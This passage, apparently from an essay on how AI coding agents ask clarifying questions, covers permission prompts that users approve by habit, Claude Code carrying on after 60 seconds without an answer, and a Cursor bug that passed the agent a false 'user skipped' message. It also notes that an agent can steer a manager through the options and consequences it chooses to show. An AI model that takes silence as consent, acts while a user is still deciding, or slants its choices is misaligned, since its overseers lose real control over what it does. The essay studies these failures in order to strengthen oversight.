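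An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default caught 89% of the same commands.

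The company used this study to support a product change, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes did not change. The result applies most directly to requests for permission. The manager has to think of an answer to a question such as "Which customers do you mean?", though choosing from a long series of option menus could become as routine as responding to permission prompts.

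People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Perhaps the plans were worse than the individual commands, but a plan also shows how the agent has interpreted the whole task. *SWE-chat* similarly reports that the step at which Claude Code finishes a plan and prepares to act made up only 0.1% of its actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before users interrupted.

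### When nobody answers

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent that asks a question pauses its work until someone responds. This leaves the decision to the overseer, but one unanswered question can hold up hours of work.

In July 2026, Claude Code began to continue without an answer whenever a question went unanswered for 60 seconds. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again (2026)* describes how the agent asked one user which approach to take, then chose one and started work while the user was still thinking.

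Thariq, the Anthropic employee who maintains the question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that the tool had stopped waiting for answers by default because people had complained about questions blocking long jobs. He apologised and said the change should have been optional. He had not designed the tool as a safety barrier, but some users had come to rely on it as one. Anthropic then made waiting the default again and let users choose a time limit.

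An agent can also mistake silence for a decision. The bug report *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes this in Cursor, another coding product. When a user had not yet answered a question, the software sometimes told the agent, after anything from 44 seconds to three hours, that the user had skipped it and wanted the agent to continue. The agent received the same message when a user really did skip a question, so it could not tell the difference. If the question was whether to delete something, the agent could take the message as consent.

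### What usage logs can and cannot show

Logs show when an agent asked, what options it offered, which one the user chose and whether the user objected later, but not whether the question was necessary. The answer might have been in a file, or every option might have been acceptable. A user can also give a bad answer to a good question, and may not discover the problem until after the session.

Questions that the agent should have asked are even harder to find, because when the agent guesses instead of asking, the log contains no question. Interruptions may point to some of them. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and some of these might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first. But others corrected ordinary mistakes, and 5% of interruptions came from people who had changed their requirements.

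The way sessions were selected and labelled adds further uncertainty. *SWE-chat* misses sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely, which may include some of the worst misunderstandings. Language models assigned many of the labels in both datasets, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check their labels. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

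A developer could have the agent record its best guess before it sends each question. If the guess nearly always matches the answer, the agent could probably ask less often about similar matters, unless a mistake would be serious. Recording guesses would not help with questions that the agent never considers, and a leading question would make the guess look better than it is.

### Getting more reliable answers

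Offering options makes a question quicker to answer and can remind the manager of a possibility. But if the agent offers only "no purchase in 12 months" and "closed accounts", a manager who means expired trials may choose the closer of the two. It helps to include a "something else" option, or to ask an open question first when the manager is likely to have a view. The agent can also vary the order of the options, which evens out the effect of order across many conversations but doesn't remove it from any one of them.

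Showing the consequences helps a manager who has no definition ready. The agent could write, "The purchase rule would remove 4,210 customers, and 312 of them have unpaid invoices. The closed-account rule would remove 380, and none of them do." The manager can judge these results without knowing anything about the database. Planning software can calculate such consequences exactly, and Tang and colleagues suggest also using it to rank the questions. In most office work, the agent has to predict the consequences, so it may leave out the one that matters. It can also influence the manager by choosing which consequences to mention.

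Allowing "don't know" as an answer reduces invented answers, as the study of the fictional Act showed, and the closed questions in requirement trees already permit it. But the agent still lacks the fact, so it may have to ask someone else, explain the question better or choose an action it can undo. A busy manager may also say "don't know" just to end the conversation.

Before acting, the agent can restate the manager's answer and say what it is about to do. Suppose the manager's first answer is wrong 10% of the time. With the shop's original payoffs, correcting a wrong answer turns a loss of 20 into a gain of 10. If the manager notices the mistake in the restatement with probability $r$, the restatement adds $0.1 \times 30 \times r = 3r$ to the expected result. If the extra message lowers the result by 1, it is worthwhile only when $r$ is above one-third. If the manager noticed mistakes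 as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the restatement would add only about 0.4 before subtracting that 1. Restating is therefore most useful before a few important actions, and the manager is more likely to notice a mistake if the restatement shows the consequences than if it repeats the same words.

If the manager doesn't reply, the agent can state an assumption and do the work it can undo, such as archiving records instead of erasing them. It should record that the manager hasn't answered, so that neither the agent nor later readers of the log mistake the assumption for a decision. It should wait for an answer before permanently deleting the records. An automated check can enforce that wait even when the manager approves requests without reading them. However, Anthropic's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and no such check can determine which customers the manager meant.
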